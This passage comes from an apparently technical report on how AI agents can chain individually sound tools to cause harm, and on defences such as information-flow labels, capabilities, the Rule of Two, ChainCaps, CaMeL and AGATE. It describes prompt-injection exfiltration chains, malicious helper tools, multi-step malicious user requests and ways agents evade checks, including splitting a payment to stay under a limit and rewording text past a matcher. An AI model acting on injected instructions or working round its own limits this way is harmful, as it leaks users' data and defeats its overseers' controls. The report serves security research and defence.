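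Every tool in this example works correctly and comes from an honest supplier. The chain computes nothing and only copies text from one place to another. The attacker could already publish a post, but gains authority through the agent, which can open files on the user's computer. A separate check on each call might pass all three, so a defence has to track what data moves between them.

### How the census sorted and tested tools

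Zhao and colleagues used a language model to label each tool with any of the three capabilities it appeared to have, based on its name, description and input format. Three people then reviewed the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote, which left 5,666 tools that looked usable. The reviewers worked from the model's summary and reasoning, so its mistakes may have influenced them, and they averaged only 21 seconds per tool.

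The researchers then ran the tools in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. They asked the agent to use each tool by name and, where possible, planted a fake secret or marked text to see whether the tool would read or send it. Only 1,062 tools passed. The census may have missed some usable tools among the other 4,604, because about 30 percent of the servers needed accounts that the researchers could not easily open, and others needed complicated software or did not run reliably.

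Among the tools that passed, 1,043 had exactly one of the three capabilities. Two had all three, including one that runs any command on the computer. A reviewer could reject that tool after examining it alone, but most of the others are allowlist entries that become too broad only in combination.

Tools that are useful to attackers are also hard to remove, because people often install them for the same capability that attackers use. Tools for sending data were most common on email and communication servers, 37 percent of which had one. Social media servers were the most likely to have tools that read outsiders' text, and software development servers were the most likely to have tools that read private data.

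### What the census does not measure

Of the 370 servers, only nine had more than one of the capabilities, and only two had all three that the attack needs. Most attacks would therefore need a user who had installed tools from several servers.

The census does not show how often users do this. The counts in the table allow about 37.6 million ways to fill the three roles, but only combinations that somebody has installed can cause harm. Stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code, give a rough indication of use. Of the 370 servers, 82 had at least 100 stars, but a star does not show that someone uses the server or which others they use with it.

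It is also unknown whether human approval would prevent the theft. Many agents ask the user before they call a sensitive tool, and a user who reads the request might refuse it. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic's usage figures, according to which about 20 percent of new users and over 40 percent of experienced users let the agent run without asking.

### Ten chains and seven model settings

Zhao and colleagues built ten chains, mostly from popular servers, to test whether the tools would work together. They made nine by randomly combining tools from different servers and the tenth from three tools on one server. They tried each chain ten times in Cursor, with approval requests switched off and the default choice of model.

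Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain worked eight times. The one that never worked combined a web reader, a work planner and a tool for naming folders in a music collection. The researchers suggest that a model combines tools more readily when they seem to belong to the same task.

They also tested one typical chain, which fetched a web page, read a file and sent an email, with six named models and Cursor's default. They used five agent programs and three styles of instruction, with five attempts at each combination. Adding up the results for the named models gives:

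| Model | Successful thefts | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 | 75 |

The tools were the same each time, so the differences come from the models and the software around them. Nine of GPT-4.1's 12 failures to resist occurred in the program Codex, which accounted for only 15 of the model's 75 attempts. A safety result for a model in one program may not hold in another.

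These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. The two zeros are encouraging, but they cover only one chain and three fixed styles of instruction. Even if the attempts were independent, 75 failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 4 percent. An attacker who can post the same instructions where thousands of agents will read them might find that rate high enough.

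### Three parties who can choose the sequence

In the census, an outsider combines the tools through a prompt injection. A malicious user can also combine them by asking the agent to carry out the steps, and an agent can combine them unprompted while pursuing a legitimate task. The outsider, the user and the agent start with different amounts of authority, so they gain different things.

| Composer | How they influence the sequence | What they may gain |
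|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Text or a tool description that the agent reads | Effects that only the agent or its user could cause before |
| Malicious user | Direct requests | Effects that the agent can cause but the user cannot |
| The agent itself | Its own choice of steps | A way round a limit on its task |

If every tool met the strict condition from the start of this report, which is to preserve an acceptable state for every input, it would not matter who chose the sequence of tool calls. How well weaker protections work depends on who chooses it. For example, a filter for injected instructions does not stop a malicious user, whose requests arrive through the proper channel.

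### A harmful helper among sound tools

An outsider can also influence an agent by supplying one of its tools. *Les Dissonances*, presented by Li, Cui and colleagues at a security conference in February 2026, examines what one malicious tool can do to the sound tools around it. It shows how a supplier can get a tool into sequences that the developer intended for other tools, though it does not test a set made up entirely of harmless tools.

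Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions. A tool for finding financial news, for example, requires a company's stock symbol instead of its name. The researchers added a tool described as converting names into symbols. The agent called it before the news tool, even though the model already knew the symbols.

Once the malicious tool is in the sequence, it can pollute the task by returning false information. In one test run, the agent was looking up the price of Netflix shares and a malicious tool changed the symbol to Nike's. The tool can also harvest data by requesting more than it needs. For example, a tool described as an address checker can request the user's current location, and the agent may supply it from earlier in the conversation. The framework keeps one tool from reading another's results directly, but the agent can pass those results on when a tool requests them.

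Li, Cui and colleagues automated these attacks with a program called Chord. They started with 281 tools from LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular frameworks for building agents, and could run 66 of them without paying for accounts or setting up complicated systems. For each of the 66, Chord wrote malicious tools designed to run before or after it, then tested whether an agent would call them. Chord made five attempts in each position and counted the original tool as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded.

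| Attack | Vulnerable targets, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Inserting a malicious tool before or after the target | 50 |
| Harvesting data | 48 |
| Polluting information | 45 |

A target counted as vulnerable if a single attack succeeded, so these figures do not measure how likely an attack is to work on a particular run. A target could also be vulnerable without having a fault. The news tool worked as described, but its requirement for a symbol gave the malicious tool a plausible reason to be there.

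The main tests used GPT-4o. When the researchers tried the LangChain attacks on other models, the less capable ones were harder to exploit:

| Model | Inserted before the target | Inserted after the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 42.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 57.9% | 21.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout 17B | 25.9% | 13.5% |

Llama 4 Scout often failed to follow the required order or wrote invalid tool requests, which broke the attack along with the task, but it was not more cautious. In the census, by contrast, the two newest models resisted every attempt. The attacks also differ in how easy they are to notice. A capable model may notice that emailing a private file has nothing to do with a request for recent posts, but converting a company's name into a symbol is a sensible step in finding its news.

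Reviewing descriptions in advance may not catch a malicious helper. Some toolkits load tool descriptions from a remote server when the agent starts, so a supplier can show a harmless description to the reviewer and a different one to the agent.

### Return-to-tool

Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* explicitly compares attacks on AI agents to return-oriented programming. Park uses the term "return-to-tool" attack for a prompt injection that turns an agent's approved tools against the person or company the agent serves. The approved tools are the gadgets, and the attacker's prompt is the chain that joins them. "Return-to-tool" refers to what the agent does with its own permissions after the injection has delivered the instructions.

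Park works for TrendAI, the enterprise business of the security vendor Trend Micro, which has a commercial interest in showing that existing protections are inadequate. He describes the attack as "not a bug you can patch" and says that most agents that read untrusted input and call a tool are exposed. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* supports these claims with three demonstrations. TrendAI built the test systems itself, so the demonstrations show what can happen in such designs but not how many companies use them.

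| Agent's job | Its database access | What the injected text made it do |
|---|---|---|
| Answer support requests | Supposedly read-only | Publish login tokens and other keys in a comment that the attacker could read |
| Set the priority of support requests | Read and write | Encrypt every customer's email address with the attacker's passphrase |
| Extract details from passports | Read and write | Copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's record |

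In the passport case, customers could upload a document and see only their own record, while the agent could read everyone's. This difference, which TrendAI calls a privilege gap, is the authority the attacker gains. The attack also needed no new way to send data, because the system already showed customers their extracted details for confirmation.

The second and third demonstrations are weaker evidence that harmless tools can combine to do harm than the comparison with gadgets suggests. Both agents could read and change far more of the database than their jobs required. A tool that could only set the priority of the current request could not have encrypted the customers' addresses, and a tool that could only fill in the current customer's passport details would have had no access to anyone else's. Following OWASP's advice to use narrow tools and permissions would have prevented both attacks,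 even if the injections had still fooled the models.

To test how widely the passport attack worked, TrendAI tried 200 injections on each of 13 models, for 2,600 runs in total. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one injection. That is a low threshold, but it matters if an attacker can keep trying different versions. TrendAI does not present the results as a ranking of the models. In the encryption case, it names six models on which the attack worked, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, all of which are now old.

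### The read-only database tool

The first demonstration used a real MCP server that let agents query a database but was supposed to prevent changes. The server ran each request inside a read-only transaction, a group of database operations that are not allowed to change anything, but it did not ensure that the whole request stayed inside the transaction. A request could therefore end the transaction and then change the database.

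TrendAI's agent received a support request containing injected instructions. It made two calls to the database tool, one to read the secret tokens and one to write them into a comment that the attacker could see. The "read-only" label would have misled a developer choosing tools for an allowlist. It also misled a coding agent that TrendAI asked to look for security problems in the server. The coding agent first reported that access was limited to reading, and found the fault only after the researchers asked whether it was sure.

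The fault was public long before the demonstration. The server's developers stopped supporting the original version in July 2025, and the monitoring company Datadog described the problem that August. But a packaged copy remained on Docker Hub, a site for distributing software, where it had more than 100,000 downloads. TrendAI reported it on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed the report two days later and then removed the copy.

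Unlike the tools in the census, this one was faulty. It was also too general, which a reviewer could have discovered by examining it alone. Developers could have patched the fault, or given the server a database account without write permission instead of relying on its label. Either measure would have prevented changes to the database.

That would not necessarily have kept the tokens secret. The agent's job also included posting replies that customers could read. If it had a separate tool for this, it could have read the tokens with the database tool and published them in a reply, even with both tools working as labelled.

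### A malicious user who asks for ordinary steps

A user who wants an agent to do something harmful can divide the job into requests that look harmless. Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *STAC*, give an example in which someone wants to destroy an important document:

1. The user asks the agent to compress the document to save space.
2. The user asks it to delete the original, since a compressed copy now exists.
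3. The user asks it to delete all compressed files, which are supposedly old downloads.

The third call destroys the only remaining copy of the data. Deleting the compressed files might have been safe before the first two calls, but those calls changed what the files contained and whether other copies existed. A reviewer who judged the third call by itself would miss this. Few reviewers would call a file-deletion tool harmless, though, so the study tests whether individual calls look safe. It doesn't test whether a set of tools is safe when none of them is dangerous alone.

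The researchers generated 483 such cases, each with two to six tool calls, in simulated settings such as banking, travel and office work. One model planned a chain in which every call except the last looked harmless, and ran the calls to check that they worked. Another model wrote matching user requests. The researchers then gave the agent under test a conversation that already contained the earlier calls, and a model playing the attacker had up to three turns to persuade the agent to make the last call.

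Across eight models, including GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, the attack succeeded in 80.0 percent of cases on the first of these turns and 91.2 percent by the third. Magistral Small had the lowest final rate, 77.8 percent, which the researchers attribute partly to the model's limited ability to carry out the tasks.

These high rates do not mean that the agents carried out nine in ten complete chains. They had not made the earlier calls themselves, and the test measured only whether they would finish. The same model, GPT-4.1, also planned the attacks and judged their success, although the simulated systems gave it real changes to check. Two comparisons give a better idea of how much the chains contributed:

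| Setting | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 390 simulated cases | Last step requested without the earlier conversation | 72.8% |
| 390 simulated cases | Last step requested after the earlier conversation | 95.1% |
| 32 tasks with real MCP tools | Steps improvised by the attacking model | 12.5% |
| 32 tasks with real MCP tools | Chains prepared and tested in advance | 35.5% |

In the simulations, most attacks worked even without the earlier conversation, so composition had little to do with many of the agents' failures. The conversation still raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. Attacks succeeded much less often with the real tools. There, the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions and had to discover what files and data existed, whereas in the simulations the attacker had full information from the start.

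Telling the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of the whole conversation helped only briefly. For GPT-4.1, it reduced the attack success rate on the first turn from 87.4 to 58.6 percent, but by the third turn the rate had risen to 86.7 percent. Instructing a model to consider the whole sequence therefore does not guarantee that it will recognise that the sequence leads to harm.

The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, so its percentages are out of date. *Lumen-bench* (2026) includes newer models but tests openly harmful requests instead of chains. It pairs each harmful request with a similar legitimate one, such as paying a bribe and paying an authorised invoice. This separates models that refuse from those that cannot use the tool. In 271 of 2,733 pairs where the model completed the legitimate request, or about 10 percent, it also took the harmful action. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed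 all 110 of its legitimate requests and took no harmful actions in the paired tests.

The two studies use different models and tasks, so the gap between 10 and 91 percent does not measure the effect of splitting up a harmful job. But a request to clear out old downloads contains nothing like the word "bribe" that would give a model a reason to refuse. Li, He and colleagues also cite a 2025 Anthropic report on an espionage operation in which the attackers divided their work into small, innocent-looking tasks.

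How much authority a malicious user gains depends on what they could do without the agent. Someone who is already allowed to delete the document gains none by having an agent delete it. The risk is greater with a shared agent that can reach other people's files, because the user can use it to do things their own account would not permit.

### An agent that works round its own limits

An agent may also combine its tools harmfully without being asked to. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares models that can only write text with models that can also use tools, given the same prompts and rules. Some models that followed the rules in text broke them once they had tools. Some agents also devised multi-step strategies to get past safety limits without being told to.

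The study separates attempted violations from those that took effect. A blocked call does no damage, but it shows what the agent tried to do, and the same attempt might succeed with different tools. Given the comparison, developers also cannot rely on a model's good answers in a chat as evidence that it will follow the same rules when it can act.

Suppose a company lets its purchasing agent make payments of up to $100 and asks it to settle a bill for $180. The agent could pay $100 and then $80. No outsider has deceived it and each payment is within the limit, but the total is more than the company meant to allow without approval. A limit on the total paid towards each bill would prevent this, because the software would count the first payment when checking the second.

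## Rules on what may pass between an agent's tools

A limit on total spending would stop the purchasing agent from splitting its $180 bill, but someone has to anticipate that combination before they can write the rule. An agent with many tools has too many combinations to review.

A developer who examines 20 tools one at a time does 20 reviews, but those tools form 380 ordered pairs of different tools (20 × 19) and 6,840 ordered triples (20 × 19 × 18). The order matters because an agent that reads a private file and then sends an email can leak the file, whereas an email sent before the agent read the file cannot contain its contents. A 21st tool adds one review, but also 40 pairs and 1,140 triples. Even these counts are too low, because an agent can call the same tool twice or make more than three calls, and a pair that is safe with some inputs may be harmful with others.

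### Labels that stay with the data

A developer can avoid most of this work by labelling data instead of reviewing sequences. Suppose a payroll file has the label "finance staff only". Software around the agent gives the same label to every copy, summary or translation of the file, and the email tool may send anything with that label only to finance staff. This restriction applies however many tools the data has passed through, so the developer has to describe 20 tools instead of judging 6,840 three-tool sequences.

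This method is called information-flow control. *SPA* (2026) describes confidentiality labels, which limit who may receive the data, and integrity labels, which record how much to trust their source, so that a stranger's text cannot determine where a payment goes. One system, FIDES, keeps both labels for everything the planning model has read and checks them before each tool call. Control-flow integrity was an earlier attempt to restrict how parts of a program join, but attackers could evade it by changing only the data, which labels track.

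Developers still have to decide how the two labels interact. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes two policies for FIDES. The permissive policy allows a call that breaks the confidentiality rule if no untrusted text has influenced the agent, while the restrictive policy blocks the call regardless. The permissive policy protects against an outsider's injection, but not against a malicious user or an agent that leaks data while pursuing its own task.

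Labels are harder to use with language models because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input a model used. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says the output must therefore carry the labels of all the inputs. Once an agent has read a payroll file and a stranger's email, everything it writes counts as both confidential and untrusted, so the agent may be unable to finish legitimate work.

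In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this problem, known as label creep, in open-source programs that call language models. Between 12 and 14 percent of the items the programs inserted into prompts had no visible effect on the output. Their tool examines a model's internal attention to its input and, in a test with an agent, removed about half of the unnecessary labels. But they set it to miss about 1 percent of the real flows, so it gives no strict guarantee.

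### The confused deputy and capabilities

Labels describe data, but an agent may also misuse its own permissions on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler had permission to write to any file in its own directory, because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

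The code for writing the output was correct when written, but it became unsafe when the compiler got the extra permission. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, its user and its own installation. The compiler had no way to specify which one it was using to open a file. Forbidding the billing file's name would not have been enough, because the directory contained other sensitive files and some users might have had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

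Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and grants permission to use it in a certain way. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler, even if they knew the file's name.

An AI agent can be a confused deputy too. TrendAI's passport agent could read every customer's record, although each customer could see only their own. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take. A developer could instead give the passport agent a capability for one customer's record at a time. Even if injected text named other customers, the agent could not then open their records.

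A capability to read data does not control what the agent then does with that data. An agent with one capability for reading salaries and another for writing to a supplier could copy the salaries into a message to the supplier, so the developer also needs a rule on what may pass between the two.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The simplest such rules depend only on what an agent can do, and need no labels. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of sending information out, because an agent with all three is open to data theft by prompt injection. Zhao and colleagues counted the same three abilities in their census of MCP tools. For an agent with 20 tools, the developer answers 60 questions, three per tool, and checks whether the tools together provide all three abilities.

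Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", does not trust filters to make the combination safe. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues of 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Attackers who kept adapting their methods beat most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

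The trifecta covers only the theft of data. An injection that makes an agent delete files doesn't need to send anything out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore widens the last condition. Until models can reliably resist injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
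- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must supervise the agent. Meta's example is an email assistant, which would normally have all three:

| Properties kept | Restriction on the email assistant |
|---|---|
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders |
| A and C | It has no access to sensitive data or systems |
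| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person approves the draft |

Meta's diagram originally marked every pair of properties as safe. Willison objected that an agent with A and C could still do harm without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B should work in a sandbox or away from real systems. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule sounder but leaves the developer to decide which systems matter.

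The rule also assumes that the user is trustworthy. In an example from Li, He and colleagues, an agent needed only B and C to destroy a document in three innocent-looking steps. Meta says that the rule is no substitute for least privilege and does not address agents' mistakes.

Both rules can also be stricter than necessary. An assistant that reads strangers' messages, checks a private calendar and sends replies has all three properties, even if it never puts calendar details in a reply. To let it work unsupervised, the developer needs a way to check which data goes into each message.

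### Permissions that can only shrink

*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks this for agents using MCP. The program sits between the agent and the tool servers and examines each call and result. Each piece of data has a budget listing the operations that may still use it and where, such as sending it to web addresses under a certain domain. Data can lose permissions as it moves through a chain of tools, but can never gain any.

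When a tool combines inputs, its output keeps only the permissions that appear in every input's budget and in a limit set for that tool. If tool *t* turns inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into output *y*, then

*B*(*y*) = Pass(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

where *B* is a budget, Pass(*t*) is the tool's limit, and ∩ keeps only the permissions that two sets share. Before the agent sends, writes or runs anything, the program checks that all the data behind the call has the necessary permission.

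Suppose a user asks for a summary of a salary file and some public news. The summarising tool's own limit allows both display and sending.

| Step | May display to the user | May send outside |
|---|---|---|
| Read the salary file | Yes | No |
| Fetch the news | Yes | Yes |
| Summarise both | Yes | No |
| Display the summary | Permitted | |
| Email the summary to an outside address | | Refused |

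The rules allow the chain that ends with the display but block the one that ends with the email. Rewording the summary or saving it to a file first would not change this, because no step can restore the missing permission. The proof works step by step, like the one for harmless tools at the start of this report. Harrison and colleagues' undecidability result concerned systems whose commands could add rights, which no step here can do.

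When a company wants to release a summary of restricted data, an authorised person can issue a signed token that permits one particular request and works only once.

Jiang and colleagues argue that budgets are more practical than a single label per value. With ten possible destinations, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of permitted destinations. A system with one label per value would need a label for each set, while a budget needs only ten yes-or-no entries. On recorded attacks, ChainCaps blocked 2.6 to 3.7 times as many as a model of FIDES's basic policy, but the researchers did not run the full FIDES system.

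### Results of the ChainCaps tests

The main test had 82 tasks, 56 of them attacks and 26 ordinary work. Jiang and colleagues ran each task three times with five models, using real tools. Without ChainCaps, every model completed all the ordinary tasks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without ChainCaps | Attacks that succeeded with it | Ordinary tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
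| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% | 3.6% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5% | 3.6% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 53.6% | 2.4% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 53.0% | 0% | 96% |

Each model faced 168 attack runs, so the highest remaining rate, 4.8 percent, is eight successes. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that ran code or shell commands or used injected instructions. In some, the agent wrote a script to run later or passed data between programs inside a shell, where ChainCaps could not detect the transfer. Jiang and colleagues chose tasks that concentrate on unsafe combinations, so the rates without protection do not measure how often attacks succeed in normal use.

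ChainCaps relies on manifests, files that specify what each tool reads, what it can affect and which permissions its output may keep. A separate test compared manifests of different quality:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages of blocked attacks correspond to 11, 10 and 3 out of 11, so the test may have been small. Even so, the naive manifests let most attacks through and stopped half of the legitimate work. ChainCaps reduces the number of judgements a developer has to make, but each one matters more because the software applies it to every chain.

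Label creep also affects ChainCaps. It cannot detect which part of the conversation a model used to write a message, so it also keeps a budget for the whole conversation. After the agent has read the salary file, it can no longer email a summary of the news, even if the summary uses nothing from the file. On a set of difficult but legitimate tasks, the false alarm rate was 45 percent. Resetting the conversation's budget between tasks lowered it to 20 percent.

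### CaMeL's fixed plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, limits label creep by having the agent plan its tool calls before it reads any outside text. One model sees the user's request and writes the plan as a program. A second model reads emails and web pages but cannot call tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that this separation keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context. The program is written in a restricted form of Python, and each tool call must pass a check on where its data came from, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025).

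Suppose a user asks an agent to send confidential minutes to the address in a meeting invitation. The plan is to open the invitation, extract the address and send the minutes. Text hidden in the invitation cannot add a step, because the plan already exists, but it could still cause the second model to extract the attacker's address. CaMeL would record that the address came from the invitation, and a rule could forbid sending confidential minutes to an address from that source.

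*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) tested CaMeL on 105 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. All 105 failed, even with the checks on data switched off. The fixed plan was enough to stop them, which suggests that few of them resembled the example of the changed address.

Most available figures on CaMeL's overhead come from developers of competing defences. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran CaMeL with 15 openly available models, 13 of them small. *ToolFence* (2026) measured CaMeL's speed on 200 AgentDojo cases with a larger model, Qwen3-max.

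| Measure | No defence | CaMeL | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | 2,322 | 20 | Xu and colleagues |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 59.4% | 24.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| Text processed per task, in tokens (short pieces of text) | 28,000 | 93,700 | Xu and colleagues |
| Time per task | 6.31 seconds | 81.7 seconds | *ToolFence* |

Part of the loss comes from models that could not write working programs. One model returned no code in 68 percent of its tasks, while the largest Gemma model's programs failed in only about 3 percent. A stronger model may therefore lose less useful work. However, *AgentSys* (2026), which presents another rival defence, also found that CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 29.97 percent of ordinary tasks. Larger models need extra text too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median task with GPT-4o needed 2.82 times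 as much input and 2.73 times as much output.

Xu, Liu and Nakayama propose a defence called CapLite, which lets the agent change something only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other target. Otherwise the agent must ask, so in the example it would ask the user to confirm the address from the invitation. CapLite does not rely on a model to write the security rules. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against it, and the agent used less text than an undefended one. But the agent completed only 28.1 percent of ordinary tasks, and CapLite does not restrict what it writes in a message to a permitted recipient.

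### AGATE's approvals and text matching

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each tool call as the agent makes it, without requiring a plan in advance. The system checks separately whether someone authorised the action and whether the data may go to its destination. In one example, a maintenance guide includes an instruction to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public internet address record. The value is actually a server password. The agent may be allowed to read the file and update the record, but that does not mean it may publish the password.

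AGATE accepts an approval only from the company's settings or from the software that displays approval requests to the user. In another example, an attacker writes in the agent's saved memory that the user has approved all refunds. The agent can read this note, but AGATE does not count it as an approval. The Rule of Two could miss this attack, because it applies within a session and the agent might save the note in one session and act on it in another.

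A user's approval covers one exact request, including the recipient and the amount. By default it expires after 30 minutes or three uses. The company can also approve a type of payment in advance with a limit on the total, which would have stopped the purchasing agent's second payment. Each advance approval has its own limit, though, so an agent that holds two could spend more than the company intended.

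CaMeL runs the whole plan, so it can record where every value came from. AGATE instead keeps samples of the text an agent has read and looks for them in what the agent tries to send. It can work with existing agent programs, but a model can evade this check by rewording the text. This happened in a test where a forged approval told the agent to permanently delete mail. AGATE blocked the first attempt, but the agent changed the inputs and its next call reached the simulated deletion tool.

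The results do not show how much protection AGATE adds. Its 153 attack records mostly describe what agents do without it. The nearest thing to a comparison uses 12 business tasks on two agent programs, one where AGATE could block calls and one where it could only record them. The agent made the targeted call in 2 of 12 tasks on the first program and in all 12 on the second. But only the second program received an instruction carrying the test's content, and at least one of the calls was legitimate.

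The disruption to useful work is also uncertain. AGATE blocked at least one call in 6 of 11 ordinary file-processing tasks. Of the eight blocks, five stopped legitimate reuse of text, two were false matches on a file's name, and one correctly applied the company's rule. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many tasks the agent still finished, so the blocking rate cannot be compared with CaMeL's completion rates.

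### What the rules depend on

All of these rules depend on correct descriptions of tools and data. CapLite treats a tool as read-only if its name and description both start with a verb such as "get" or "list". Such a test would accept a tool with a wrong description, like the "read-only" database server in TrendAI's demonstration. ChainCaps includes a checker for common mistakes in manifests, but a malicious supplier can write a manifest that passes it and hides what the tool does.

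The software must also be able to detect every transfer in time to stop it. Once an agent can run shell commands, a single approved call may move data between several programs without another check. AGATE reports an action that took effect about 25 seconds after the tool had reported finishing and was missing from the event record. Closing one route may also push an agent towards another. When the agent's ability to run commands was restricted, the number of attack chains that achieved their effect through reading tools rose from three to eight, although AGATE did not compare the same attacks before and after.

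Finally, the rules assume that data moves only through channels the software tracks. Suppose an agent answers a customer immediately if a certain employee is about to be dismissed, and waits a minute if not. The reply contains nothing confidential, but a customer who knows the arrangement can tell from the timing whether the employee will be dismissed. Jiang and colleagues exclude such hidden channels from ChainCaps's guarantee, along with information that influences an agent through the model's hidden internal state.

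## Where the security cases match AI agents and where they differ

The table compares the main security cases with an agent that has a list of approved tools.

| Case | Fault needed first? | Who combined the parts | What they gained | What limited them afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return-oriented programming | Yes, in memory handling | An attacker | Computation and the program's authority | The rights of the program under attack |
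| Voting machine | Yes, in memory handling | Researchers | Computation and authority over the count | A genuine restart |
| iMessage image decoder | Yes, a total that wrapped round | NSO Group | Computation from drawing commands, authority from later steps | The requests its sandbox allowed |
| Password store with linked lists | Yes, one flipped bit | An attacker | A secret, with almost no computation | What the store held |
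| `mov` programs and page-fault machine | No | Researchers | Computation only | The rights they already had |
| Altered `ping` | No, but someone had to change the file | Whoever changed it | Administrator rights for the file's users | Almost nothing on that computer |
| Program in seccomp strict mode | No | The program's author | Computation only | Four system calls and the open connections |
| Website script lists | Yes, one that admits the attacker's text | An attacker | The visitor's authority on the site | What the visitor's login allows |
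| Approved commands under `sudo` | No | A permitted user | Administrator rights | Fixed options, if the administrator set any |
| Agent with approved tools | Usually not | The model, alone or steered by an outsider or user | Authority, with little or no computation | Permissions, approvals and checks on data |

Agents have more in common with the `sudo` case than with return-oriented programming. The model's job is to choose the calls and their inputs, so nobody has to break anything first. The usual gain is authority, and in every row where someone gained it, some part of the system already had it. Combining the parts let someone use that authority for a purpose nobody had approved.

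### What carries over to agents

When a restriction failed, reviewers had usually judged the parts one at a time, but the harm often came from combining them. The attacker controlled the combination through data that looked ordinary. Park's "return-to-tool" attack is also based on comparing these security cases to AI agents.

In *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) tested the comparison on agents that write and run software. They gave the agents 32 developer tools, after five scanners that examine each tool separately had flagged none of them. One tool checks configuration files and writes a report, but cannot use the network. Another sends a summary file to a web address, but is not allowed to read files that contain passwords. If an agent runs the first tool on a file of passwords and the second on the resulting report, the passwords leave the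 computer.

Three Gemini models each carried out between 72.9 and 84.5 percent of 354 attacks of this general kind, and the newest model had the highest rate. The same 32 tools were also used for 100 ordinary tasks, so a developer who removed tools to prevent the attacks would have lost useful work.

The experiment is better evidence about reviewing tools than about a model's ability to invent attacks. In one example, the agent's work order already listed the steps of checking the configuration, assembling the report and posting the summary. The agents did much worse at setting up a hidden connection out of the computer, succeeding in only 2 of 35 attempts. Some of the tools were also broad from the start. One runs any database commands it finds in a file, and another installs scripts that later run automatically. A reviewer who considered every input could have rejected these tools individually,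 but several of the scanners looked mainly for malicious or faulty code.

Systems confused data with instructions long before language models existed. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's national computer emergency response team, CERT.at, describes how the American telephone network used a 2,600 Hz tone to control its lines, and callers discovered that a whistle at the same pitch worked too. The essay traces the problem through buffer overflows, database commands and web scripts to prompt injection. In databases, a prepared statement fixes the command before any user's text arrives, but CERT.at knows of no equivalent for language models.

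Von Hippel and Miyazono (2025), in *Research Report*, argue that AI security is a LangSec problem. In their account, attackers "stitch together unintended bits of computation", including side effects of faults and overly broad permissions, until they have a language for programming the system. Giving a model tools connects it to databases, email and code runners that hackers have attacked for decades. The old attacks still work, and the attacker only needs to make the model produce a harmful sequence of calls. However, most of the paper's examples involve a weakness in a single tool, such as a database that accepts harmful commands. These examples are better evidence that tools bring old weaknesses with them than that sound tools can be combined to cause harm.

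An agent can also become a gadget in a larger attack. CERT.at expects intruders who live off the land to move from scripting a computer's own programs to prompting an agent already on it. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) describes language models and the software around them as a rich set of gadgets that let attackers avoid better-known methods. On an office computer with an allowlist, the agent would be one more approved program that can do whatever its input describes.

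### Fewer parts and a place to check them

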